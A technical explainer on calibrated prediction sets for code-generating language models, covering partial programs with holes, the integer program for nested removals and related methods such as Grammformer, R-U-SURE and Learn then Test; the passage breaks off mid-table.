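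Noorani and colleagues also derive an estimate of how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass. The estimate is 2N₂/t², where t is the number of samples and N₂ is the number of answers that have come up exactly twice. In the example, 48 is the only such answer, so an eleventh sample would reduce the missing mass by about two percentage points. The system keeps sampling while the estimated reduction is above a threshold, which the researchers set to keep the average number of samples within a budget.

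The prediction set may also include a special item, "everything else", which stands for all answers not sampled. A set with this item always covers the correct answer, but it is uninformative. The scoring ranks every sampled answer ahead of "everything else", so calibration adds the item only if the sampled answers alone can't reach the required coverage, starting with the questions that have the highest estimated missing mass. The guarantee is marginal, and it holds at any coverage level because calibration can add the item to as many sets as needed.

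Noorani and colleagues compared their method with *Conformal Language Modeling* and with the method of *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024), at about the same average number of samples. On GSM8K at 95 per cent coverage, 16 per cent of their sets included "everything else", against 70 and 61 per cent for the other two methods. On a task of recognising geometric shapes, at 60 per cent coverage, the figures were 7, 40 and 38 per cent. The advantage was smaller on questions about dates at 70 per cent coverage, where the figures were 25, 32 and 51 per cent. These benchmarks had only 250 or 300 questions each. The older methods were not designed with an "everything else" item, so the researchers added one to make the comparison possible.

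The missing mass describes what the model tends to answer, which may be wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an estimated missing mass of zero, even though the correct answer has not been sampled. Noorani and colleagues derive their method for a model whose answers follow the true distribution. Coverage does not depend on this assumption, because calibration includes the confident mistakes too, but when the assumption fails, the system may add "everything else" to the prediction sets for the wrong questions.

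### Choosing from the list

If the user of a code generator has good tests, the system can run them on each program in the list and return one that passes, so no one needs to read the list. A longer list then only adds computing time, and coverage is the probability that the search succeeds. The user could also skip calibration and sample until a program passes, but calibration helps the user predict how many samples to draw and recognize when the search will probably fail.

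Unlike the benchmarks, a new request usually comes without tests. The user may have a few examples of the desired behaviour, but wrong programs can pass these too. For a database query, the system can run all the candidates and group them by result. That shortens the list, but a user who asks which stadium had the most concerts still can't tell which group is right without already knowing the answer.

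Removing near-duplicates also shortens a list. Li and colleagues merged answers whose similarity exceeded 0.9, which consistently made the sets smaller and, in their view, easier to inspect. This is risky with code, where `t2.year > 2013` and `t2.year > 2014` are almost the same text and a filter based on wording may discard the one the user needs. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, the filter is part of the calibrated procedure, so the count of misses includes correct answers lost in this way. Li and colleagues merged answers after calibration, so their guarantee does not account for such losses.

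The reader must choose among the remaining programs. On DS-1000 at ε = 20 per cent, GPS drew 22.5 samples on average, which contained 4.6 different programs. Five short snippets are easy enough to compare, but five 200-line programs are harder, especially if they differ in only a few places and the differences aren't marked. Quach and colleagues themselves call large output sets unwieldy. Shahrokhi and colleagues found that sets became smaller as the models solved more of the problems, so the models of 2026, which are far ahead of GPT-4o mini, should produce smaller sets.

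Length remains a problem even for a good model, because the alternatives at each uncertain place multiply. A program with three uncertain places and three plausible versions of each has 27 possible combinations. If the model gets each place right half the time, independently of the others, one sample in eight is entirely correct, and 90 per cent coverage takes 18 samples. A single program with holes in those three places covers all 27 combinations and shows the reader where the uncertainty is.

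## Partial programs as prediction sets

A hole, written `??`, marks where part of a program has been removed. A partial program is a program with holes, and filling every hole gives a completion. The prediction set consists of all completions. In the concert query, the condition `t2.year > ??` has one completion for every whole number, so this short condition represents infinitely many queries.

Khakhar and colleagues allow far more than numbers. In their definition, a hole can hold any sequence of tokens, including the empty one. If a partial program y has h holes, with the text y₀, y₁, …, y_h before, between and after them, its set of completions is

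$$\pi(y)=\{\,y_0\,s_1\,y_1\,s_2\cdots s_h\,y_h \;:\; s_1,\dots,s_h\in\Sigma^*\,\}$$

where Σ is the vocabulary of tokens and Σ* contains every finite sequence of them. Most of the resulting completions are nonsense that no database would run. They don't matter, because coverage only requires the correct program to be somewhere in the set and no one has to read the rest. The reader sees the remaining text and the places of the holes. If the set contains the correct program, all of the remaining text occurs in that program, in the same order.

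### Where holes can go

Khakhar and colleagues require each hole to replace a whole subtree of the syntax tree, which rules out fragments with a lone bracket, such as `print([??)`. The tree of `print([1,2,3])` has six nodes, so there are six ways to make a single hole:

- `??`
- `??([1,2,3])`
- `print(??)`
- `print([??,2,3])`
- `print([1,??,3])`
- `print([1,2,??])`

The numbers 2 and 3 cannot share a hole, because no node covers just these two. Khakhar and colleagues also mention `print([??])` as a readable result, but this needs a tree with a separate node for the list's contents. Syntax trees vary by tool, and the researchers leave the choice of tool to the user.

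The method also limits the number of holes to m, which the user chooses. Without this limit, it could remove many small leaves and return something like `print([??,??,??])`. A single hole for the whole contents is easier to read, but it makes the set larger. For example, `print([??])` can become `print([4])`, which the three-hole version excludes because its two commas remain.

When a program's errors are far apart, a low limit on the number of holes (m) can force the removal of correct code too. With m = 1, a single hole has to replace a subtree that contains all the errors. If the errors are in two clauses of a query, and both clauses are attached directly to the top of the tree, that subtree is the entire query. Khakhar and colleagues include a Python example in which the set with one hole misses the correct line, although they found that one hole was usually enough.

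### Two holes in the concert query

The concert query joins the table `stadium`, abbreviated t1, with the table `concert`, abbreviated t2. The model's query differs from the reference in two places, and the partial program, with m = 2, has a hole in each:

| Part of the query | Model | Reference | Partial program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | `t2.year > 2013` | `t2.year > 2014` | `t2.year > ??` |
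| Grouping | `GROUP BY t2.stadium_id` | `GROUP BY t1.stadium_id` | `GROUP BY ??` |

Filling the holes with `2014` and `t1.stadium_id` gives the reference query, so the set contains it. The set also contains the model's own query, the same query with any other year, and longer queries with a condition such as `t2.year > 2014 AND t1.capacity > 20000`. It does not contain a query with `t2.year >= 2015`, even though this is equivalent to the reference condition for whole years, because the operator `>` is outside the hole and is fixed.

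The year is the only real mistake. The join keeps only rows where `t1.stadium_id` equals `t2.stadium_id`, so grouping by either column gives the same result. The second hole is needed only because the researchers compare the text of the queries, not their results.

### A missing join

In another of the paper's examples, the model leaves something out. The reference query joins three tables (countries, car makers and car models) and counts the models made by American companies. The model's query joins only the first two, so it counts the companies instead. Everything in it also occurs in the reference, but the join with `model_list` is missing. The method returns this partial program:

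`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS t1 JOIN ?? ON ?? WHERE t1.countryname = "usa"`

In the model's query, the first hole was a table and the second was the condition for joining it. To get the reference query, we can put `car_makers AS t2` in the first hole and the following text in the second:

`t1.countryid = t2.country JOIN model_list AS t3 ON t2.id = t3.maker`

This filling is a condition followed by another join. The set contains the reference only because a hole can hold any text, not just the kind of text it replaced. The second hole alone would have been enough, but the method places holes without access to the reference.

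The example works because there is a hole where the missing text belongs. Holes can only replace text the model has written, so the method cannot insert one where text is missing. Suppose the model had left out the `LIMIT 1` at the end of the concert query, which restricts the result to one stadium. The holes for the year and the grouping would not cover this omission, because the text after them would still end without a limit. The method would have to replace the last piece of the query with a hole, even though that piece is correct.

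### What it means to contain a program

Khakhar and colleagues describe the contents of a prediction set in three ways that do not always agree:

- **Token reading.** The formal definition allows any sequence of tokens in a hole.
- **Subtree reading.** When they explain how removing a subtree affects the probability of the set, they speak of filling the hole with all possible subtrees. Taken strictly, this means that a condition can only be replaced by another condition, and a table by another table.
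- **Node check.** To count the misses in calibration, they go through the nodes that remain in the partial program and check whether each of them occurs in the reference tree.

The paper's introduction also requires the completed program to be valid. This makes no difference to coverage as long as the reference programs are valid themselves. The three descriptions, however, give different answers in several cases:

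| Difference between model and reference | Token reading | Subtree reading | Node check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year, replaced by a hole | covered | covered | covered |
| Unnecessary `WHERE` clause, replaced by a hole | covered | missed | covered |
| Missing join, with a hole beside the gap | covered | missed | covered |
| Missing join, without a hole | missed | missed | covered |
| `x - y` instead of `y - x`, without a hole | missed | missed | covered |

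If a hole replaces an unnecessary `WHERE` clause, the token reading lets the user leave it empty, but the subtree reading does not, because empty text is not a valid `WHERE` clause. For the missing join, the subtree reading excludes the reference query but still allows another correct one. SQL accepts a join in parentheses in place of a table, so the first hole could hold a join of `car_makers` with `model_list`, and the result would be the same.

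The last two rows are more serious, because the node check accepts a wrong program without any holes. In the car-makers example, every node of the model's query has a counterpart in the reference, so the check requires no holes. The `FROM` clauses of the two queries differ, since one has an extra join, but the check doesn't detect this because it compares such nodes by kind, and a missing clause leaves no node to compare. It can't compare their full text, because that would also reject `WHERE t2.year > ??`, which differs from its counterpart in the reference.

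The paper's description of the check does not specify whether the order of the nodes matters. If it does not, `x - y` passes when the reference is `y - x`, as in the table. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) states the condition more formally and also requires the links between the remaining nodes to occur in the reference tree. This requirement does not catch swapped operands, because both expressions link the same operator to the same names. It also misses the missing join if the tree lists all joins side by side under `FROM`. Even an output containing only the first line of a correct ten-line function could pass with nothing removed.

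The PAC guarantee can hold under any of the three descriptions, because removing more of the tree never turns a covered example into a miss, but it applies only to the description used to count the misses. Suppose that 8 per cent of a system's queries fail the node check, and another 5 per cent pass it but lack a clause at a place without a hole. The system meets an error level of 10 per cent by the node check, but 13 per cent of its sets do not contain the reference query under the formal definition. Khakhar and colleagues do not report how often the node check and the formal definition give different results.

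The node check supports a weaker conclusion for the user than the formal definition does. It suggests that the remaining parts belong in the correct program, but not that the program is complete apart from its holes. It would be easy to run a stricter test that treats the partial program as a search pattern, with a wildcard for each hole, and checks whether the reference matches it.

### A single hole for the whole program

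The method can always reach 100 per cent coverage by removing the whole tree, as Xu and colleagues note. The partial program is then `??`, and its completions are all possible programs, so the set gives no information about which program is correct.

Returning only this hole is the same as abstaining. Partial programs also allow many answers between a full query and abstention, because a query can lose a number, a condition or several clauses before only a single hole is left. The answers closest to abstention are of little use. For example, `SELECT ??` covers almost every query that reads from a database, and it gives the user hardly more information than `??`.

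### Sketches

Programs with holes are older than language models. In program sketching, a programmer writes the outline of a program and leaves the difficult details to a tool called a synthesizer. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), developed a language for this with one basic hole, `??`, which stands for an unknown constant. Programmers can use it to build holes for longer expressions.

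*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a minimal example. The programmer writes `y = x * ??` and requires y to equal `x + x`, and the synthesizer fills the hole with 2. A less obvious example is the sketch `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`. With 0 and 1 in the holes, it finds the rightmost 0 in the binary digits of x, and with −1 and 0, the rightmost 1. The sketch contains solutions to both problems, and the programmer's specification determines which one the synthesizer must find.

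The number of candidates can exceed 2³⁰⁰, so the synthesizer can't try them one by one. It looks for a completion that works on a few inputs, and a second tool searches for an input on which this completion fails. If the tool finds one, the synthesizer adds it to the inputs and tries again. The final completion is certain to meet the specification for all inputs up to a fixed size. For a sketch of the AES cipher, the synthesizer found more than 1,024 constants after examining only 600 candidates.

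This certainty comes from the specification, which a user of a language model usually doesn't have. The programmer of a sketch also chooses where to put the holes, leaving out details that the synthesizer can work out. In a partial program from a language model, the holes mark places where the model may be wrong, and often no tool can identify the correct completion.

### Grammformer

In *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Grammformer to leave holes in code as it writes. In one example, a developer has stored a program's first command-line argument in a variable and starts a new line. The next line will probably read the second argument, but the variable name is hard to guess. Grammformer suggested `?? = sys.argv[2]`, and the developer's actual line was `ID = sys.argv[2]`. An ordinary model suggested an unrelated line.

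Grammformer builds a line of code from the top of the syntax tree down. At each step, one part of the model picks an unwritten unit, such as an expression or an argument list, and another part writes it out, possibly with new unwritten units inside. The first part can also stop the process, and all remaining unwritten units then become holes. The researchers had first tried a model that writes from left to right and can insert a hole like any other token. It produced fragments such as `szconv.??)`, with a closing bracket but no opening one. Khakhar and colleagues avoid this problem by removing whole subtrees.

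Guo and colleagues trained Grammformer with a reward that has two equal parts. The first, RegexAcc, treats each hole in a suggestion as a wildcard for any non-empty text. It is zero if the correct line doesn't match the suggestion, and otherwise it is the number of tokens in the suggestion divided by the number in the correct line. The line `ID = sys.argv[2]` has eight tokens, counting brackets and the dot, and the suggestion has seven of them, so it scores 7/8. The second part measures how much the suggestion overlaps with the correct line, and gives partial credit to suggestions that don't match.

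The balance between the two halves of the reward determines how cautious the model is. On C# code, Grammformer averaged a RegexAcc of 0.47 and 7.5 tokens per suggestion. With RegexAcc as the only reward, the score rose to 0.51, but the suggestions shrank to 5.8 tokens.

This training does not limit the share of wrong suggestions. No suggestion can score more than 1, so an average of 0.47 implies that at least 47 per cent of them matched the correct line. That lower bound is far below the coverage that a user of prediction sets would ask for. Guo and colleagues also tried stopping when the probability of the text falls below a fixed threshold. They chose this threshold on held-out data but did not bound the number of misses. Such a bound would probably be easy to add. If the model always wrote the units in the same order, stopping earlier would only enlarge the set, and the binomial count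 would apply.

### R-U-SURE

*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) uses an existing language model without retraining it. The method draws 31 completions of a program from the model and takes the most probable one as the suggestion. It then treats all 31 as programs the user might have in mind, and marks the parts of the suggestion that the user would probably have to change. The marked text stays visible to the user.

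The method chooses the marks that would be most useful on average over the samples. In the researchers' simplified illustration, a correct token earns 1 point if unmarked and 0.7 if marked, because the user spends time checking it. A wrong token loses 1 point if unmarked and 0.3 if marked. If a token is right in a share q of the samples, it scores an average of 2q − 1 points unmarked and q − 0.3 marked, so marking is better whenever q is below 0.7.

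Marks can also go where holes cannot. Johnson and colleagues point out that Grammformer's holes must match units of the grammar, so they cannot single out a few uncertain statements in a longer list. Holes that replace whole subtrees have the same limitation. Their own method can mark part of a list, and it can place a small mark between two tokens where code may be missing, so an omitted join could get its own mark.

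The researchers tested the method on 45,000 code completions in four programming languages. To measure how well the marks predicted the user's changes, they used the F1 score, which is high only if most changed tokens are marked and most marked tokens are changed. The method scored 72 out of 100, against 64 for the best rule that marked individual low-probability tokens.

These marks have no coverage guarantee because the method never compares them with correct programs. If all 31 samples contain the same wrong year, the year counts as certain and stays unmarked. Johnson and colleagues assume a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose samples vary as much as the programs users want. The results in *R-U-SURE?* suggest that this assumption was only partly true. The marked suggestions averaged 109 points when another sample from the model stood in for the user's program, but only 84 when they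 were scored against the code in the actual files.

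## Choosing which subtrees to remove

R-U-SURE compares 31 samples to decide which parts of a suggestion to mark. Khakhar and colleagues use a single output and its token probabilities. For a given threshold τ, their method looks for the smallest removal that makes the remaining text probable enough. Calibration then determines how strict τ has to be.

### What each leaf costs

The model writes a program by taking the most probable token at each step, and a parser turns the program into a syntax tree. Each leaf v of the tree gets the value

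$$\ell_v=-\ln p(v\mid \text{ancestors of } v)$$

A leaf's negative log probability, −ln p, is 0 when the model is certain of the leaf, 0.69 when p is one half, and 2.30 when p is one tenth. The sum over all leaves measures how improbable the whole program is. In practice, the method approximates p with the token probability.

When a hole replaces a subtree, the values of its leaves drop out of the sum. The hole itself adds nothing, because it accepts any text: its probability is 1, and −ln 1 is 0. (One sentence in the paper gives holes a value of 1, but the formulas use 0.)

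The method requires the remaining sum, L, to be at most τ. The model assigns the whole set of completions a probability of e^(−L), so this probability must be at least e^(−τ), which is 30 per cent for τ = 1.2 and 61 per cent for τ = 0.5. A lower τ therefore forces the method to remove more. These percentages are not coverage, since the model's probabilities may be far too high.

Usually many partial programs meet the requirement, and the single hole `??` always does. The method picks one that removes the fewest nodes. This favours holes at leaves with high values, because removing those leaves lowers the sum most.

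Because τ limits the sum of the leaf values and not their average, long programs lose more leaves. If a program has 50 leaves, each with a value of 0.05 (a probability of 95 per cent), the sum is 2.5. At τ = 1.2 it must lose at least 26 leaves, although none of them looks doubtful. Long programs are more likely to contain an error, but these values don't show where it is, because they are all equal.

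### The concert query at two thresholds

Here is a simplified tree for the model's version of the concert query, without the clause that sorts the results. The values are invented.

```
query
├── SELECT:  t1.name, t1.capacity         0.05
├── FROM:  stadium joined with concert    0.10
├── WHERE
│   ├── column:  t2.year                  0.05
│   └── number:  2013                     1.20
└── GROUP BY
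    └── column:  t2.stadium_id            0.90
```

The tree has eight nodes, and the five leaves add up to 2.30.

At τ = 1.2, the method has to remove leaves worth at least 1.10. Removing the year is enough, and no other single leaf is. The result is the same whether the limit m on the number of holes is 1 or 2.

At τ = 0.5, the method has to remove at least 1.80, which is more than any one clause contains. With m = 2, it can put one hole at the year and another at the grouping column, which leaves 0.20. With m = 1, it has to remove the entire query, because no smaller subtree contains both.

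| τ | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | `t2.year > ??` (1 node removed) | `t2.year > ??` (1 node removed) |
| 0.5 | `??` (8 nodes removed) | `t2.year > ??` and `GROUP BY ??` (2 nodes removed) |

The reference query differs from the model's query in its year and grouping column. At τ = 1.2, the set excludes the reference query because it keeps the model's grouping column. At τ = 0.5, both sets contain the reference query, but only the one with two holes is useful.

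### The integer program

For larger trees, finding the smallest removal is best done with a solver. Khakhar and colleagues write the problem as an integer linear program, in which the variables are whole numbers (here 0 or 1) and the objective and all constraints are linear. They solve it for all thresholds together because the sets have to be nested.

Let τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K be a grid of thresholds. For each threshold τᵢ and each node v of the tree, there are two variables:

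- αᵢ(v) is 1 if a hole replaces the subtree that starts at v.
- βᵢ(v) is 1 if v is missing from the partial program, because of a hole at v or at a node above it.

The solver minimises the number of missing nodes, added up over all thresholds:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{v}\beta_i(v)$$

It does so under six constraints:

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Σᵥ αᵢ(v) ≤ m | The partial program has at most m holes. |
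| αᵢ(v) ≤ βᵢ(v) | A hole at v removes v. |
| βᵢ(v) ≤ βᵢ(w), for each child w of v | Removing a node removes everything below it. |
| βᵢ(v) ≤ αᵢ(v) + βᵢ(u), where u is the parent of v | A node can be missing only if there is a hole at the node or above it. |
| βᵢ₊₁(v) ≤ βᵢ(v) | A node that is missing at one threshold is also missing at all lower ones. |
| Σᵥ ℓᵥ · (1 − βᵢ(v)) ≤ τᵢ | The values of the remaining leaves add up to at most τᵢ. |

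The method needs two kinds of variables because it limits the number of holes but minimises the number of nodes removed. In `print([1,2,3])`, a hole for the list removes four nodes, so β is 1 for all four and α is 1 only for the list. Without the constraint involving the parent node, the solver could set β to 1 for any node while leaving every α at 0, and the limit m on holes would have no effect.

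The paper gives the nesting constraint with the inequality reversed, as βᵢ(v) ≤ βᵢ₊₁(v). Everything removed at the lowest threshold would then have to stay removed at all higher ones, and the solver would return the same partial program for every threshold in the grid. The version in the table matches the paper's description of nesting.

The grid has steps of 0.01. If it runs from 0 to 5 and the tree has 30 nodes, the integer program has about 30,000 variables. Khakhar and colleagues found that the choice of grid had little effect on the results as long as it covered the useful range. They warn that too many thresholds could make the method more conservative. But the number of misses that the binomial count allows does not depend on the number of nested thresholds, so a finer grid should mainly make the integer program larger.

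### Why a nested chain is enough

For each input, the solver returns a chain of partial programs y₁, …, y_K, one for each threshold. This is the chain for the concert query with m = 2:

| τ | What the partial program leaves out | Nodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 and above | nothing | 0 |
| 1.10 to 2.29 | the year | 1 |
| 0.20 to 1.09 | the year and the grouping column | 2 |
| 0.15 to 0.19 | the `WHERE` clause and the grouping column | 4 |
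| 0 to 0.14 | everything | 8 |

Nesting already affects the result here. At τ = 1.5, a hole at the grouping column would also be enough, because it leaves 1.40, and it would remove one node, as a hole at the year does. But at τ = 1.2 the year must be removed and the grouping column can stay, so the hole at τ = 1.5 must also be at the year to form a nested chain.

The binomial count was derived for a different kind of set, one that contains every output with a score of at least τ. The model's own probabilities don't produce sets of this kind that can be written with a few holes. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that any nested chain is nevertheless equivalent to thresholding some score. On the grid, we can write this score down directly. The score of a program y′ is the highest threshold at which the set still contains it:

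$$\tilde f(x,y')=\max\{\tau_i : y'\in\pi(y_i)\}$$

where π(yᵢ) is the set of completions of yᵢ. If no set in the chain contains y′, its score is −∞.

In the example, the reference query scores 1.09 because it needs both holes. A query that differs from the model's only in the year scores 2.29. A query that selects other columns is only in the set of all programs, so it scores 0.14. The model's own query is in every set, so it gets the highest value on the grid.

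To prove the theorem on the grid, we have to show that the programs with a score of at least τᵢ are exactly the completions of yᵢ:

1. If y′ is a completion of yᵢ, then τᵢ is one of the thresholds in the maximum, so the score of y′ is at least τᵢ.
2. If the score of y′ is at least τᵢ, then y′ is a completion of some yⱼ with τⱼ ≥ τᵢ. The set for the lower threshold contains the set for the higher one, so y′ is also a completion of yᵢ.

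Only the second step uses nesting. If a chain were not nested, so that the set at τ = 1.2 contained a program missing from the set at τ = 0.5, no score could reproduce both sets, because any score that admits a program at 1.2 also admits it at 0.5.

If partial program A is missing every node that partial program B is missing, then every completion of B is also a completion of A. Each hole in B lies within a hole in A, and we can fill A's hole with the text B has there, including whatever fills B's holes. For example, every completion of `print([1,??,3])` is also a completion of `print(??)`.

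The score depends on the input, the model and the grid, but not on the calibration examples, as the proof of the binomial count requires. The PAC guarantee therefore also holds here. The score can take only as many values as there are thresholds, so many programs share a score, but Vovk's version of the proof allows for ties. Khakhar and colleagues state the theorem for all real values of τ except the finitely many at which the partial program changes, and they lower the calibrated threshold slightly to avoid those values.

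### Calibrating the chain

No one has to compute the score for all possible programs, which could be intractable. Calibration only needs the number of misses at each threshold:

1. Choose the grid, the limit m, the error level ε and the failure probability δ.
2. For each of the n calibration inputs, let the model write a program and solve the integer program for it.
3. At each threshold τᵢ, count the examples whose reference program is not in the set, according to the node check.
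4. Choose the highest threshold with at most k misses, where k comes from the binomial count.

For a new input, the model writes a program, and the system solves the integer program again and returns the partial program for the chosen threshold. If the chain starts with `??`, which covers every program, at least one threshold passes whenever there are enough examples for the binomial count to give a k.

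Suppose there are 100 calibration queries, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which gives k = 3. If the five lowest scores of the reference queries are 0.14, 0.31, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.83, the threshold is 0.50. With m = 2, a user who then asked for the concert query would get the version with two holes.

The solver doesn't have to find the best solution. For their related method, Zhang and colleagues note that it is enough to use the same procedure, even a heuristic one, on the calibration examples and new inputs. The same holds here if the procedure always returns a nested chain. This matters because hard instances can take a long time to solve. Xu and colleagues, who solve a similar problem, stop their solver after 24 seconds per program.

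The model's output must also be valid code, because otherwise there is no tree to remove nodes from. Khakhar and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1 per cent of outputs could not be parsed, and they suggest sampling again when this happens.

### Greedy removal

Simpler methods can also build the chain, since any nested chain works. Khakhar and colleagues compare their method with a greedy baseline that starts from the full program and repeatedly makes the removal that lowers the sum most per node removed. The baseline calibrates the threshold in the same way, so it has the same guarantee.

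The greedy method can't undo an early choice that turns out badly. For example, a tree's root might have two children, a leaf A with a value of 1.0 and a node D with two leaves, B and C, valued at 0.8 each. The tree has five nodes and a total value of 2.6, and m is 1.

| τ | Greedy chain | Integer program |
|---|---|---|
| 1.80 to 2.59 | A (1 node) | B (1 node) |
| 1.60 to 1.79 | A (1 node) | D with B and C (3 nodes) |
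| 1.00 to 1.59 | whole tree (5 nodes) | D with B and C (3 nodes) |
| 0 to 0.99 | whole tree (5 nodes) | whole tree (5 nodes) |

A greedy method removes A first because it has the highest value. The only larger hole that includes A is the whole tree, so nothing is left at any threshold below 1.60. The integer program starts with B, a less doubtful leaf, so it can keep A down to a threshold of 1.00. Averaged over the grid, the integer program removes 3.15 nodes and the greedy method removes 3.46. One drawback of nesting is that the integer program does worse than the greedy method at thresholds between 1.60 and 1.79.

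The integer program weights all thresholds equally, although the system will use only the one that calibration selects. Its solution can therefore include a worse partial program at that threshold if this allows better ones at thresholds the system won't use.

### Results on SQL and Python

For SQL, Khakhar and colleagues used PICARD (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021), a method for keeping a language model to valid queries. The underlying model is T5-3B, fine-tuned on Spider, a collection of questions about many databases with a reference query for each question. At each step, PICARD takes the most probable next tokens and rejects those that would break SQL's grammar or refer to a column that does not exist. In one example, it prevents a smaller model, T5-Large, from writing `cell_phone` for a column called `cell_number`. Without PICARD, 12 per cent of the queries from T5-3B caused an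 error when executed, while 2 per cent were unusable with it.

These checks do not help with the concert query, because 2013 is as valid a year as 2014. They may also distort the leaf values, because tokens that pass keep their original probability even if PICARD has just rejected the model's first choice. If the leaf values come from these probabilities, the correct name `cell_number` would look uncertain although the model had few valid alternatives, and a hole might replace it.

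For Python, the researchers used Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI trained further on public code. The problems came from the APPS and HumanEval collections. Codex received a description of the problem and the first lines of a solution, and had to write the rest.

The table shows the results at an error level of 15 per cent and δ = 0.01. All figures are approximate.

| | SQL (PICARD) | Python (Codex) |
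|---|---|---|
| Nodes removed by the integer program | 45% | 55% |
| Nodes removed by the greedy baseline | 55% | 65% |
| Coverage of the model's top output, with nothing removed | 70% | 74% |

Both methods reached the required coverage at every error level, with similar coverage rates, so the integer program removed about ten percentage points fewer of the nodes with no apparent loss of coverage. Xu and colleagues ran both methods again in 2026 on three newer open models, using Python problems from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. The greedy method again tended to remove more, most clearly on MBPP.

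The amount removed is still large. PICARD's top query was already correct for about 70 per cent of the questions, so the method had to raise coverage by only about 15 percentage points, yet it removed an average of 45 per cent of the nodes. A method that could identify the wrong queries could have removed far less. The paper does not report how the removal varied across queries, so some may have stayed whole while others shrank to a single hole. Khakhar and colleagues attribute much of the loss to errors of the underlying model.

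The researchers also measured how often the correct program was among the model's k most probable outputs. Coverage rose only slightly as k increased, which they see as a reason to use partial programs instead of lists. The most probable outputs may well be small variations on the first, which would explain why they add so little. Lists of random samples, as in *Conformal Language Modeling*, can be more varied, but the researchers did not test them.

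Codex's 74 per cent on APPS does not mean that it solved 74 per cent of the problems. Codex had the first lines of the reference solution to work from, and the paper's examples show sets for single lines of code. The node check may also have accepted some incomplete programs.

Scholak and colleagues trained their SQL model on the 7,000 examples in Spider's training set. Khakhar and colleagues also used 7,000 Spider examples but did not specify which ones. If these were the same examples, the model would have seen the reference queries in training. The prediction sets would then still reach their coverage on other training examples, but the threshold would probably be too high for new questions.

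The coverage of the top output suggests that this did not happen, or not on a large scale. A model usually does much better on examples it was trained on, but the top output's 70 per cent coverage is close to PICARD's score on Spider's test set, where 71.9 per cent of its queries matched the reference. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the matching rule for the test set ignores values such as years.

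Both models are long out of date. PICARD with T5-3B had already lost its lead on Spider when *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* appeared in July 2023. In January 2023, *Graphix-T5* reported that a modified version of the same model, also with PICARD, returned the correct result for 77.6 per cent of the test questions, compared with 75.1 per cent for the original. The models of 2026 are far stronger and should need fewer removals at the same error level. The comparison between the integer program and the greedy baseline is more likely to hold for newer models than the percentages are.

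### Why more holes hardly helped

In the concert query, a second hole saved six of the eight nodes. In the experiments, however, the average amount removed barely changed as m increased. Khakhar and colleagues conclude that one hole is usually enough, presumably because most errors are in one place, though they say this needs more analysis.

Xu and colleagues found a stronger effect in their method, which uses a similar optimization problem without the nesting constraint. On MBPP, a single hole gave the best results, and allowing two or more made the method remove more. They suggest that when a model's probabilities are unreliable, allowing more holes spreads the removed nodes over several places and leaves some errors only partly covered.

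In the concert query, for example, suppose the real error is in the `FROM` clause, where the model was confident. At τ = 0.5 and m = 2, the method still puts its holes at the year and the grouping column, so the set misses the correct query. With m = 1, it removes the whole query, so the set covers the correct one by accident. If the calibration set has many such cases, m = 2 produces more misses than m = 1 at the same τ. Calibration must then choose a lower τ for m = 2, which removes more from every other query and can cancel the benefit of the second hole.

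## Sets that need not be nested

The integer program of Khakhar and colleagues solves for all thresholds together, so a part that is missing at one threshold is also missing at every lower one. This can force it to remove more than necessary. Suppose a model writes the query `SELECT name FROM concert WHERE year > 2013`, with these invented leaf values:

```
query
├── SELECT:  name            0.20
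├── FROM:  concert           1.00
└── WHERE
    ├── column:  year        0.65
    └── number:  2013        0.65
```

The tree has six nodes, the values add up to 2.50, and m is 1. At τ = 1.5, the method has to remove leaves worth at least 1.00, and a hole at the table is enough. At τ = 1.2, it has to remove at least 1.30. A hole at the table is no longer enough, but one at the `WHERE` clause is just enough. A nested chain that starts with the table can't switch to the `WHERE` clause, because the only larger hole that includes the table is the whole query.

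| | τ = 1.5 | τ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each threshold solved separately | table (1 node) | `WHERE` clause (3 nodes) |
| Nested, starting with the `WHERE` clause | `WHERE` clause (3 nodes) | `WHERE` clause (3 nodes) |
| Nested, starting with the table | table (1 node) | everything (6 nodes) |

Xu and colleagues dropped the nesting constraint because of such losses, as Zhang and colleagues had done earlier. Without the constraint, the proof of the PAC guarantee no longer works. Suppose the reference query reads from a table called `festival` and is otherwise the same. With separate solutions, the set at τ = 1.5 contains the reference, but the set at τ = 1.2 does not, even though it has more nodes missing. Lowering the threshold can therefore add misses, and a threshold with too many misses may lie anywhere on the grid.

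### Every threshold as a hypothesis

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For each threshold on the grid, the hypothesis is that its true miss rate exceeds ε. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold.

For misses, the test's p-value is the probability that a Binomial(n, ε) variable is at most the number of misses on the calibration set. The threshold passes if this probability is below δ, the same condition as in the binomial count.

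When many thresholds are tested, a bad one may pass by luck. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one bad threshold passes. If a procedure keeps this rate at most δ, then with probability at least 1−δ every threshold that passes is good. The user can pick any of them, even after comparing them on the same calibration data.

The simplest such procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. It quickly becomes too strict as that number grows. With 100 examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it allows 2 misses if there are 5 thresholds and none if there are 50. A grid from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.01 has 501 thresholds, so even a threshold with no misses fails.

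### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The user orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually starting with the safest. For partial programs, the safest is the lowest τ, at which the whole program is one hole. The procedure then tests each threshold in turn at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies every threshold before it.

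Here is an invented example with 100 calibration queries, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so that the limit is 3 misses:

| τ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
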